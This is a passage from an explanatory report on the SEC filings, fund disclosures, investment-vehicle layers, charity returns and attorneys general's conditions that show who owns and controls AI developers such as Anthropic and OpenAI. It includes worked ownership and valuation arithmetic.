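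Searching for the person who ultimately owns a stake is also of little use when the shareholder is a state-linked fund. The chain of ownership ends at a city or provincial government, so a register that requires a natural person might list a fund manager or nobody. A prospectus that names the government body is more useful, though it still doesn't show whether officials use the stake to influence the company or simply wait for it to rise in value.

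## Reports filed by investors

A prospectus describes a company's owners at the time it goes public. After that, evidence of who owns the company comes from reports by investors, which also cover some companies that are still private. US law requires reports from large investment managers, from holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and from mutual funds. The quarterly accounts of technology companies that have invested in AI developers also include some information about their stakes.

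### Form 13F

Congress created this report in 1975 so that the public could see more of what large institutions own. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), a manager must file the report if it decides how to invest at least $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities. A manager that reaches this figure at the end of any month must file four quarterly reports, starting with the December quarter, even if its holdings later fall below $100 million. The rule covers banks, pension funds, many foreign managers and ordinary companies that invest their own money. It exempts people who invest only for themselves, so a billionaire could buy shares in an AI company in his own name without having to file this report.

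For each holding, the manager reports the company, the class of share, the number of shares and their market value on the last day of the quarter. It also reports how many of the shares it can vote. This count can leave out shares that the manager does vote, because a manager that votes only on routine matters, such as uncontested board elections, reports having no voting authority.

Managers list only securities on an official SEC list, which consists mainly of shares traded on US exchanges. Shares in OpenAI therefore don't appear, nor do shares in Zhipu and MiniMax bought in Hong Kong. Managers also leave out short positions, which are bets that a share's price will fall. A manager that owns 10 million Nvidia shares and has sold another 10 million short has no net stake in the company but still reports 10 million shares. Like the ownership table in a prospectus, the form doesn't name the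 manager's clients.

The report is due 45 days after the quarter ends. A fund that buys shares in January and sells them in March does not report them. A manager can ask the SEC to keep a holding confidential, usually because it is still buying or is betting on the outcome of a merger. The first request can cover up to a year. The manager must disclose in the public report that it has left something out, and it has six business days to publish the holding once confidentiality expires.

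The main terms of Form 13F have not changed recently. PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025) describes a September 2025 notice in which the SEC asked to keep using the form and its $100 million reporting threshold. Staff guidance from March 2026 keeps the 45-day filing deadline.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, three days after managers' reports for the September quarter were due. The first reports to cover the company will show holdings on December 31 and are due February 16, 2027. If a manager bought shares on the first day of trading, the public may not learn of it for 89 days.

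### Index funds and common ownership

The same few fund managers are among the largest shareholders of most big US technology companies. They run index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, roughly in proportion to its size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all belong to the S&P 500, so a fund that tracks that index holds shares in all four. In 2025, Vanguard and BlackRock, the two largest index-fund managers, each held roughly 6% to 9% of the shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and of Alphabet's main class of voting shares.

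These holdings also give index funds an indirect interest in Anthropic. Suppose a manager's funds own 8% of Amazon and 8% of Alphabet, Google's parent. Through the two companies' stakes, the funds' indirect economic interest is

0.08 × 14.6% + 0.08 × 13.4% = 2.24%,

worth about $25 billion at the offer price. The manager's Form 13F will list any Anthropic shares its funds buy directly, but a reader has to work out the indirect stake from several other documents.

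Economists disagree about whether such common ownership weakens competition between companies. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) tested this idea on US airlines, using a measure of market concentration that treats rival airlines as partly connected if they have the same shareholders. Fares rose on routes where this measure rose, and the paper estimated that common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. It found a similar pattern when it used only the ownership overlap created by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager.

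The main objection is that the measure mixes information about shareholders with the airlines' market shares, which can move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the two in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and concluded that the link with fares came from the market shares. Another objection is that an index-fund manager has little reason to spend money on influencing one company among thousands, because it earns a very small fee on each dollar it invests.

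The effect of common ownership in AI is hard to predict, even if the airline result is right. Investors who hold shares in every major developer might prefer a slower race, but they might also welcome heavy spending on chips, since Microsoft's payments to Nvidia stay within their portfolio. Index funds cannot outvote Alphabet's two founders, who hold just over half of its votes, or Anthropic's founders. Common owners would have more influence at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which have no controlling shareholder.

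### Schedules 13D and 13G

Form 13F lists a manager's whole portfolio each quarter. Schedules 13D and 13G each concern one company, and an investor must file one or the other after passing 5% of a registered class of voting shares. Schedule 13D requires the investor to explain where the money came from, what it intends to do with the stake, and what contracts it has concerning the shares. Schedule 13G is a shorter form, mainly for investors who are not trying to influence control of the company.

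The deadlines depend on the type of investor:

| Investor with more than 5% | Form | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks to influence control | 13D | Five business days after the purchase |
| Passive, with less than 20% | 13G | Five business days after the purchase |
| Passive institution, such as a bank or fund manager | 13G | 45 days after the quarter ends, or five business days after the month ends if it passes 10% |
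| Bought before the company registered the class | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter of registration |

These dates come from the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), which shortened the main 13D deadline from the ten days Congress set in 1968. The SEC argued that the longer wait let investors trade at prices that did not yet reflect important news. An investor who filed a Schedule 13D must now report any material change within two business days, and buying or selling 1% of the class always counts as material. Someone who bought 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares on the first day of trading, hoping to change how the company is run, would have had to file by November 27.

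An investor that bought its shares before the company listed can file the short form, Schedule 13G, without certifying that it is passive. A venture fund's Schedule 13G for such shares therefore doesn't show that the fund stays out of the company's affairs. If the fund buys more than 2% of the share class within 12 months, including purchases before the listing, it must file a Schedule 13D or show that it qualifies as passive.

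The line between passive and active investors may affect how hard large shareholders press AI companies on safety. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017), last updated in November 2026, allows a passive investor to tell management its views and explain how they may affect its votes. Since February 2025, the guidance has warned that an investor may lose the short form if it applies pressure, for example by making its support for the company's board candidates conditional on action on a social or political policy. An index-fund manager that threatened to vote against Microsoft's directors unless the company delayed a model might therefore have to file a Schedule 13D. That burden gives a manager with stakes above 5% in hundreds of companies a reason to stay quiet. The staff added in September 2026 that an investor can usually discuss its votes without losing the short form if the company asked for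 the meeting.

Investors can also use total return swaps to hold large economic interests without reporting them. In such a swap, a bank agrees to pay an investor the gains on a share, and the investor pays the bank for any losses. The bank often buys the shares to protect itself. In July 2026, SEC staff confirmed that an investor with a standard swap settled only in cash does not become the beneficial owner of those shares. A fund could therefore take on the gains and losses of 10% of a listed AI company and file neither Schedule 13D nor Schedule 13G. The staff's answer would not cover a fund that, as part of a scheme to avoid reporting, used the swap to tell the bank how to vote or arranged in advance to acquire the shares.

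### Who has to report a stake in Anthropic

These rules appear to require no report of either Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic.

Form 13F covers the same kind of registered share class as Schedule 13D, but managers report only securities on the SEC's official list. The cover of Anthropic's filing shows that the company applied to list only its Class A shares on an exchange. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, which don't trade on any exchange. Managers do report non-voting shares that are listed, such as Alphabet's Class C. Companies that invest their own money count as managers, so Amazon and Google aren't exempt. Amazon has long reported its shares in the electric-vehicle maker Rivian on Form 13F, but its far larger stake in Anthropic will be missing. Class N makes up about a third of Anthropic's stock, so the reports due in February can cover at most the other two-thirds.

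Investors don't have to report Class N shares on Schedule 13D or 13G because the shares generally carry no votes. Rule 13d-1(i) limits these reports to registered classes and excludes "securities of a class of non-voting securities". The rule doesn't define "non-voting". Class N holders can vote where the law requires it, for example on some changes to the shares' rights, but they can't vote for directors, so the class fits the ordinary meaning of the term.

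Class N shares can convert into voting shares. Under Rule 13d-3 (eCFR), a holder of convertible securities may have to report the underlying shares if it can obtain them within 60 days. But Class N shares generally convert only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't convert its shares and keep the votes, so the rule doesn't seem to apply to it. If Amazon sold its entire stake to one investor, however, that investor would own about 18% of Class A and would have to file.

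Amazon's remaining convertible notes do not change this, because they convert into non-voting shares. If they converted directly into Class A shares, the 12% cap on Amazon's stake probably wouldn't excuse Amazon from reporting. SEC staff accept such a cap only if it is truly binding, and one sign they list is that it cannot be waived. Amazon was free to waive its cap for the listing.

It is less clear whether the founders must file. Their company's Class F share is unlisted and appears to fall outside the registered classes, so owning it would not require either schedule. The Trust's Class T share looks exempt for the same reason. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, or 2.7% of the class, which is below the threshold.

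The seven founders could still have to report together, because the law treats people who agree to vote their shares together as a group and adds up their holdings. The founders' Class A shares come to about 1.7 billion, nearly 19% of the class. If their agreement covers how they vote those shares as well as the Class F share, the group must file a Schedule 13G by February 16, 2027. Dario Amodei might also pass 5% alone if his proxies from the two charities cover about 210 million shares.

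Other rules require Anthropic's directors and senior executives to report their trades in the company's stock, usually within two business days, so a sale by Amodei would soon become public.

### Mutual funds and private companies

Mutual funds and other registered funds report each of their investments on Form N-PORT, including shares in companies that have never listed. They state the amount they hold and the value they put on it. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which both run mutual funds, took part in Anthropic's September 2025 fundraising. Any of their mutual funds that held Anthropic shares had to report them long before the company published its prospectus.

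A reader can divide the value by the number of shares to get a price per share. Suppose one fund reports 500,000 shares in Marram Labs worth $17.5 million, and another reports 200,000 shares of the same class worth $8.4 million. The first fund values Marram at $35 a share and the second at $42. Marram has 100 million shares, so the whole company would be worth $3.5 billion at the first fund's price and $4.2 billion at the second's.

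Both funds may be acting in good faith. Marram's shares don't trade on an exchange, so each fund has to estimate their price. One might rely on the last fundraising, while the other might look at how the shares of similar listed companies have moved since. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that fund groups often disagreed about the same company and changed their prices only every two and a half quarters on average, with jumps when the company raised money again. A fund's report is therefore reliable on how many OpenAI shares the fund holds, but its valuation is weak evidence of what the company is worth on a given day.

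The public sees these reports late. In 2024 the SEC adopted rules for faster filing and monthly publication. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026) describes the agency's February proposal to reverse part of that change by giving funds 15 more days to file and publishing their holdings only once a quarter.

N-PORT also covers only a small part of a typical AI company's ownership. A mutual fund can keep no more than 15% of its assets in investments that are hard to sell, and venture capital funds don't file the form. A fund's report doesn't show any board rights or vetoes that came with its shares.

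### What investors' accounts revealed

Companies such as Amazon must describe investments large enough to matter to their own shareholders. Before Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon's accounts were among the best public sources on who owned Anthropic. They record $8 billion paid for convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and another $10 billion for non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Readers could therefore learn that the preferred shares carried no votes months before Anthropic disclosed it.

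The accounts also allowed a good estimate of the stake's size. Fortune reported that an April filing valued Amazon's notes at $42.2 billion and its preferred shares at $32 billion. Those values reflected the $380 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in February. Dividing one by the other gives

(42.2 + 32) ÷ 380 = 19.5%.

The prospectus later showed that Amazon would own 3.48 billion shares if it converted all its notes. At $83 each, they would be worth $289 billion, or 19.3% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. The estimate was nearly exact, with some luck, because Amazon had since bought more shares, which helped offset dilution from new investors. Fortune's own report put estimates in the "mid-to-high teens", which is also reasonable because Amazon's percentage depends on how many of its notes are counted as shares.

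Readers couldn't check the conversion because the terms were secret. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them. A $1 billion note becomes 478 million shares at the lower conversion price and 198 million at the higher one. At the offer price, those shares would be worth $39.7 billion and $16.4 billion respectively.

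Amazon's next quarterly report showed a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its preferred shares in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Adding that to the earlier $32 billion and the $10 billion of new purchases gives $92.5 billion, or 9.6% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time. This assumes that Amazon converted no notes during the quarter. When Anthropic listed, Amazon's issued shares were worth 10.7% of the company on the same broad count. Further conversions may explain the difference.

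These values change in jumps, usually when new investors set a price. Amazon recorded $12.3 billion of such gains in the first quarter and $50.5 billion in the second. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's gains on private investments at $62.9 billion for the first nine months, which leaves almost nothing for the third quarter. Anthropic's value probably changed over the summer, but Amazon seems to have had no new share price to work from.

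Anthropic's accounts show losses that correspond to these gains. A company that owes convertible notes may have to record a loss when the shares they convert into become more valuable. According to EconoTimes, changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts caused $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026. Most of the loss therefore reflected the growing value of investors' claims on the company, rather than spending on staff and computing.

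Amazon's accounts also show that, at the end of June, it had $15 billion left to invest under an agreement to provide up to $20 billion. According to the accounts, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the agreement expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", a term that normally covers a stock market listing. If it does here, the agreement runs until May 2029.

Alphabet's accounts are harder to use. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet recorded a $117 billion gain on its private stake. Adding the $23 billion that Google had invested before the listing gives a value of $140 billion. That would be 14.5% of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation, but 9.3% at $1.5 trillion. Google's shares made up 9.8% of the company on the broad count when it listed, including those it bought at the time. A reader who doesn't know which share price was used to calculate the gain can therefore badly misjudge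 the size of the stake. Alphabet also doesn't always name the company. In early 2025 it reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company, which press reports identified as SpaceX.

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company. Accountants usually presume such influence when the investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Under this method, Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own results. It records the stake at what it paid, adjusted mainly for those profits and losses, so its accounts do not show what the stake would sell for.

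For the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. If Microsoft's share of the losses was 27%, its stake after OpenAI's reorganization that October, OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion on this measure. If the share was 32.5%, roughly Microsoft's stake before the reorganization, OpenAI lost about $9.5 billion. Readers can't work out OpenAI's loss or Microsoft's share from the $3.1 billion alone, but if they knew one they could estimate the other.

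## Notices of private share sales and the vehicles behind them

Mutual funds report their shares in private AI companies, but most other private investors do not. Some public evidence comes from the sellers instead. A company that sells shares in the US must either register the sale with the SEC, as Anthropic did for its listing, or use an exemption. Sellers that use the most common exemptions must file a short notice called Form D within 15 days after the first investor commits to buy.

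### What Form D contains

| Field | What the seller enters |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Name, address, legal form, place and year of formation |
| Related persons | Executives, directors and promoters |
| Business | Industry and a revenue range, which the seller may decline to give |
| Exemption | The rule the seller relies on |
| Sale | Date of the first sale and type of security, such as equity or debt |
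| Amount | Dollars sought, sold so far and remaining |
| Investors | Number so far, smallest investment accepted, and whether any are not accredited |
| Payments | Brokers' commissions, and proceeds going to the related persons |

An accredited investor is an institution or person that the SEC considers able to bear the risk of a private investment. Individuals usually qualify with an income above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million, excluding their home.

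In December 2024, xAI filed a Form D reporting about $6 billion from 97 investors, each of whom had invested at least $77,593. The form has no field for buyers' names, the share price or the rights attached to the shares. A fund counts as one investor, so far more than 97 people could have supplied the money.

The amount can also be out of date. A year earlier, xAI had reported selling $134.7 million of a planned $1 billion. A company generally updates its notice once a year while a sale continues, so the first notice may cover only the earliest buyers. Form D is good evidence that a company had begun raising money by a certain date, and fair evidence of how much it had raised by then. It does not show who invested or whether they received a board seat or a veto.

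SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed 26 of these notices between 2002 and 2022, according to Transparency Lab's *the $1.5T black box*. They record $9.03 billion in fundraising, and each time SpaceX declined to give its revenue.

A prospectus can reveal much more about a private sale than a Form D, which gives the number of buyers but not their names. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus named all seven buyers in its $26 billion sale to suppliers.

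### Raising billions without a notice

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). It apparently did not file a Form D for the sale. In late May it still had no SEC filer number, according to IPO Monitor's *Anthropic, PBC* (2026). In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, all written by other companies and funds.

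This is lawful because the notice is a requirement of Regulation D, a set of SEC rules that sellers can follow to secure an exemption. Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act itself exempts any sale "not involving any public offering" and requires no notice. A company that sells only to large, sophisticated investors can rely on that section directly. It is then less certain of its exemption and loses Regulation D's protection from state registration rules, but states usually exempt sales to institutions. Even a company that uses Regulation D and fails to file doesn't automatically lose its exemption.

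The public still learned about the February sale because Anthropic announced it and named the lead investors, including GIC and the investment firm Coatue. But a company can choose which investors to name in an announcement.

### How one vehicle holds another

Investors in a special purpose vehicle, or SPV, own units in the vehicle, and its manager usually decides how to vote the shares the vehicle holds and when to sell them. Mascarenhas reports in *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* that the venture firm Thrive Capital set up a vehicle of less than $10 million for its own investors when it led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares.

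By 2025 such funds had become the main way to trade stakes in the most sought-after private companies, according to Nasdaq Private Market's *Secondary Scene 2026 Outlook* (2026). Most private companies must approve transfers of their shares and usually turn individuals away. The funds let those individuals invest indirectly and keep the company's list of shareholders short.

A vehicle can also buy units in another vehicle. Suppose an early investor in Marram Labs sells 1 million shares at $40 each to a vehicle called Tern. A second vehicle, Plover, buys 40% of Tern's units, and a third, Redshank, buys 25% of Plover's. Dr. Ruiz, a dentist, buys 10% of Redshank. Ignoring fees, her part of the Marram shares is

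0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 shares,

worth $400,000.

| Record | Names it contains | Investor it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Marram's shareholder table | Tern | Plover |
| Tern's Form D | Tern and its managers | Plover |
| Plover's Form D | Plover and its managers | Redshank |
| Redshank's Form D | Redshank and its managers | Dr. Ruiz |

None of the three notices has to mention Marram or the other vehicles, so an outsider has no way to connect the notices unless the vehicles share a manager or have similar names. Adding up the notices would also overstate the amount paid for the Marram shares, which cost $40 million, because Tern raised $40 million, Plover $16 million and Redshank $4 million, a total of $60 million. Marram received nothing, because an earlier investor sold the shares.

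Marram may know little more than the outsider does. If Dr. Ruiz sells her units to a foreign government's fund, Tern remains the shareholder. Garfinkle (2026), in *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning*, quotes Glen Anderson, a broker, as saying that in these vehicles "people are just trading units, not trading shares". Companies often don't have to approve such trades and cannot see them. The trades affect control less, since Tern's manager still casts the votes.

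Each layer may also charge fees. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites a market insider who described several vehicles with more than four layers. Their combined charges were 20% at the start, 2% a year and more than 30% of any profit. Suppose an investor puts in $100,000 for five years, and the managers take the 20% and all five annual fees at the start. That leaves $70,000 for shares. If the shares double to $140,000, the managers take 30% of the $40,000 profit, or $12,000. The investor ends up with $128,000, a gain of 28%.

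### Counting the vehicles

IPO Monitor lists 16 Form D filings made between March 3 and May 15, 2026, by 15 vehicles linked to Anthropic. One filing was an amendment. Three vehicles filed on April 9 under consecutive SEC numbers, which suggests one sponsor set them up together.

Newest Business' *AUGUREY VENTURES QP FUND, LLC* (2026) summarizes a notice filed the same day by a vehicle with "Series Anthropic SP-3" in its name. The vehicle had three investors, who remain anonymous, and was trying to raise about $800,000, judging by the page's comparison with similar offerings. The notice lists an executive officer who also appears in filings by several vehicles named after Anduril, a defense technology company.

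The true number of vehicles is probably much higher than 15. Filings show more than 170 with "SpaceX" or "Space Exploration" in their names. A vehicle can have any name, so searching for names that include "Anthropic" can miss some. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found that Destiny Tech100, a listed fund, had $134 million of exposure to Anthropic through a vehicle called Magnitude ANC III, LLC. Vehicles can also avoid Form D the same way Anthropic did.

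A vehicle's name doesn't prove that it owns any Anthropic shares, even if the name includes "Anthropic", because the SEC doesn't check this before it publishes the notice. Searches for OpenAI also find notices from the OpenAI Startup Fund, which raises money to invest in other companies.

### What fund advisers report

Investment advisers disclose more about the vehicles in Form ADV, a public report they file with the SEC and update every year. The form lists the adviser's main owners and any disciplinary history. For each private fund, it gives the gross value of the fund's assets, the approximate number of investors and the percentage of the fund owned by people outside the US. It also names any auditor and the firms that hold the fund's assets.

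If Tern's adviser reported $40 million of assets, 60 investors and 70% foreign ownership, a reader would know that about $28 million of the stake belonged to people outside the US, but not which country they came from or whether one investor supplied most of that money. Advisers don't have to name the investors or list the fund's holdings.

Venture capital advisers and those with less than $150 million in private funds can avoid full registration, but they usually still file part of Form ADV. Some small managers deal only with state regulators, and such managers may run the layers of investment vehicles with the least experienced buyers.

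### The limit of 2,000 holders

A private company must also start publishing audited accounts and regular reports if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of its shares has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act then requires the company to register that class, although it doesn't have to list the shares on a stock exchange.

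The threshold was once 500 holders of any kind. Moini explains in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that Congress raised it in 2012 so that growing companies could stay private longer. Congress also excluded most shares that employees receive as pay from the count. An AI company can therefore give stock to thousands of staff without getting closer to the limit.

A holder of record is, roughly, anyone on the company's list of shareholders, so an SPV normally counts as one holder. If a company has 300 holders of record and 50 of them are SPVs with 100 investors each, it has 250 direct investors and 5,000 indirect ones, but still only 300 holders under section 12(g). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported figures from PitchBook in September showing roughly 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI, some of them indirect.

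The SEC's Rule 12g5-1 limits this by requiring a company to count the people behind a vehicle if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding is "used primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement. QOSHE's *Inside The Murky Market Selling Pre-IPO SpaceX And OpenAI Shares* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, calls the SPV a regulatory workaround that helps companies stay private without disclosing their finances. But that effect alone doesn't trigger the rule, and most managers could argue that they set up their vehicles to earn fees or to give clients access to scarce shares. A company that cannot see the lower layers of vehicles also has less reason to know why they exist.

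The purpose of such a vehicle became an issue in January 2011, when Facebook was still private and the limit was 500. Goldman Sachs planned to sell clients up to $1.5 billion of exposure to Facebook through a single vehicle. After heavy press coverage, Goldman restricted the offer to clients outside the US, so nobody tested whether the vehicle's investors would have counted separately.

### Warnings about unauthorized shares

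Both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned the public about these vehicles. OpenAI (2025) said in July 2025 that any direct or indirect transfer of its equity without written consent was void. Its list of unauthorized offers included SPV interests, digital tokens and forward contracts, in which a buyer pays now for shares that the seller promises to deliver later. It wrote that such a purchase might "carry no economic value to you".

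Anthropic (2026) published its own warning in February and later expanded it. The company says that a sale its board hasn't approved is "void and will not be recognized on our books and records", and it bars SPVs from acquiring its stock. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic named eight unauthorized firms, including the trading platforms Hiive and Forge Global. Both platforms said they handled only transfers approved by the company that issued the shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). By August, only Unicorns Exchange remained on the list, though Anthropic cautioned that removing a firm did not mean approving its vehicles.

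In her May article, Garfinkle called it common knowledge that Anthropic's shareholder table included SPVs, which seems to conflict with the company's ban on them. Anthropic may have approved those holders before it adopted the ban, or made exceptions. Under Delaware law, a new restriction on transfers doesn't bind holders of existing shares unless they agree to it or vote for it.

Some vehicles never own the shares. They sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who keeps the stock and promises to pass on the gains. Axios considered these contracts nearly impossible for companies to police. It expected Anthropic to do little enforcement because lawsuits could have delayed its listing. If the shareholder breaks the promise, the vehicle's investors have a claim against that shareholder but may have none against Anthropic.

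Some buyers of supposed AI shares may have lost their money to fraud. In September 2026, the SEC sued a fund adviser who raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors, partly for funds meant to hold OpenAI and SpaceX shares. The agency alleges that he misappropriated at least $1.27 million (Gerut, 2026, *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*). In a separate case, the SEC alleged that two men raised more than $8.7 million from 35 investors while falsely advertising stakes in SpaceX and xAI.

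The largest of these recent cases concerns Linqto, a private-share platform that sold more than $430 million of investment units before going bankrupt. Romero (2026) reports in *SEC accuses Linqto chiefs of 'Wizard of Oz' investor deception* that the SEC accuses Linqto's top two officers of deceiving thousands of small investors.

Many people who bought into Anthropic through honest vehicles don't yet know how much they have made or lost. Early shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported on November 20 that insiders still had billions of shares locked up. Investors at the bottom of a chain of vehicles must wait for the first vehicle to sell or hand over its shares, and then for each manager in between to take a fee and pass on the rest.

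## Charity returns, court records and leaks

OpenAI has sent the SEC a draft prospectus but has not published one. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of June 8: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in November that the company plans to list in 2027. For now, outsiders have to work out who owns and controls OpenAI from records that others made for different purposes: charity regulators' conditions, a tax return, evidence from a lawsuit and some leaked papers.

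### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's investors used to hold rights to a capped share of its profits, in a company that a nonprofit controlled. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced those rights with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at closing, when the company put its own value at about $500 billion:

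| Holder | Economic interest | Approximate value | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All of them |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

The last row covers SoftBank, dozens of venture funds and thousands of employees, so the announcement left nearly half of the company unexplained.

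The foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the foundation receives more shares the further the price exceeds that target. OpenAI has not published the formula. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution. Others thought the foundation had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's view that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares.

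Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes partly from contracts, which a shareholder table would not include. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people a charity is meant to help. Delaware's officials consider OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, and both published their lists. As a result, the public knows more about the foundation's powers than it knew about those of Anthropic's Trust before Anthropic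 filed its prospectus.

The foundation's control depends on a special class of stock called Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the foundation's powers while it holds this stock. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, create most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors, or amend the charter in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder.

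On paper, this protects the foundation better than Anthropic's structure protects its Trust. Anthropic's founders and employees can together change the Trust's powers over the trustees' objection, while OpenAI's shareholders need the foundation's consent. The foundation could still agree to give up control. It would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before doing so, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so stopping the change would probably take a lawsuit.

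When dealing with safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but does not use that word for its power to remove them. This is because OpenAI's charter also allows shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain found, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board over the foundation's objection in any 12 months.

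Suppose that every share carries one vote. When the restructuring closed, the other shareholders held 74% of the shares, so to remove a director whom the foundation supported they would have needed

66.7 ÷ 74 = 90%

of their own votes. Without Microsoft they had only 47% of the total, which is too little. Microsoft can't appoint a director, but nobody could use this power against the foundation without Microsoft's support. Neither the 27% figure nor the list of board appointments would have revealed that.

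The weakest point in the foundation's control is probably who sits on its board. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards at the start. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the company. The attorneys general required a second director to leave the company's board within a year. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had named nobody, that the foundation had no chief executive, and that there was no public sign of staff overseeing the company. Several documents that define the safety committee's powers remain private.

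### The foundation's tax return

US charities don't pay income tax on most of their income, but the larger ones must file an annual return, Form 990, which the public can read. It covers a charity's revenue, spending, assets and grants, and the pay of its directors, officers and best-paid staff. One schedule covers business with insiders, and another covers organizations that the charity controls, including what percentage it owns of a controlled company. The charity doesn't have to report on the form who owns the rest of that company.

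The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025 became public on December 1, 2026, when The New York Times reported on a copy it had obtained. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. It already controlled OpenAI at the start of that year, when it had about $14 million on hand, so a charity's reported assets can be a very poor guide to its power.

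The $26.8 billion is probably the value of the warrant. If so, it is the first public figure for the warrant, which makes up 16% of the foundation's holdings in OpenAI. The figure is only an estimate, since the warrant will pay nothing if the share price falls short of the target.

The $140.2 billion is harder to interpret. If the foundation still owned 26%, the whole company was worth

$140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 = $539 billion,

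somewhat more than in October. If the company was still worth $500 billion, the foundation owned 28%. A rise in the share price seems more likely, but the dollar figure alone cannot settle it.

The return also becomes public months after the year it covers. A charity whose year ends in December must file by May 15, but an automatic extension moves the deadline to mid-November. The figures were 11 months old when the public saw them, and in those months OpenAI raised money at valuations of $852 billion and then $1.25 trillion. If the foundation had sold shares in January 2026, it might not have to report the sale on this form until November 2027. A charity must give a copy of its return to anyone who asks, but it can take another 30 days to answer a written request.

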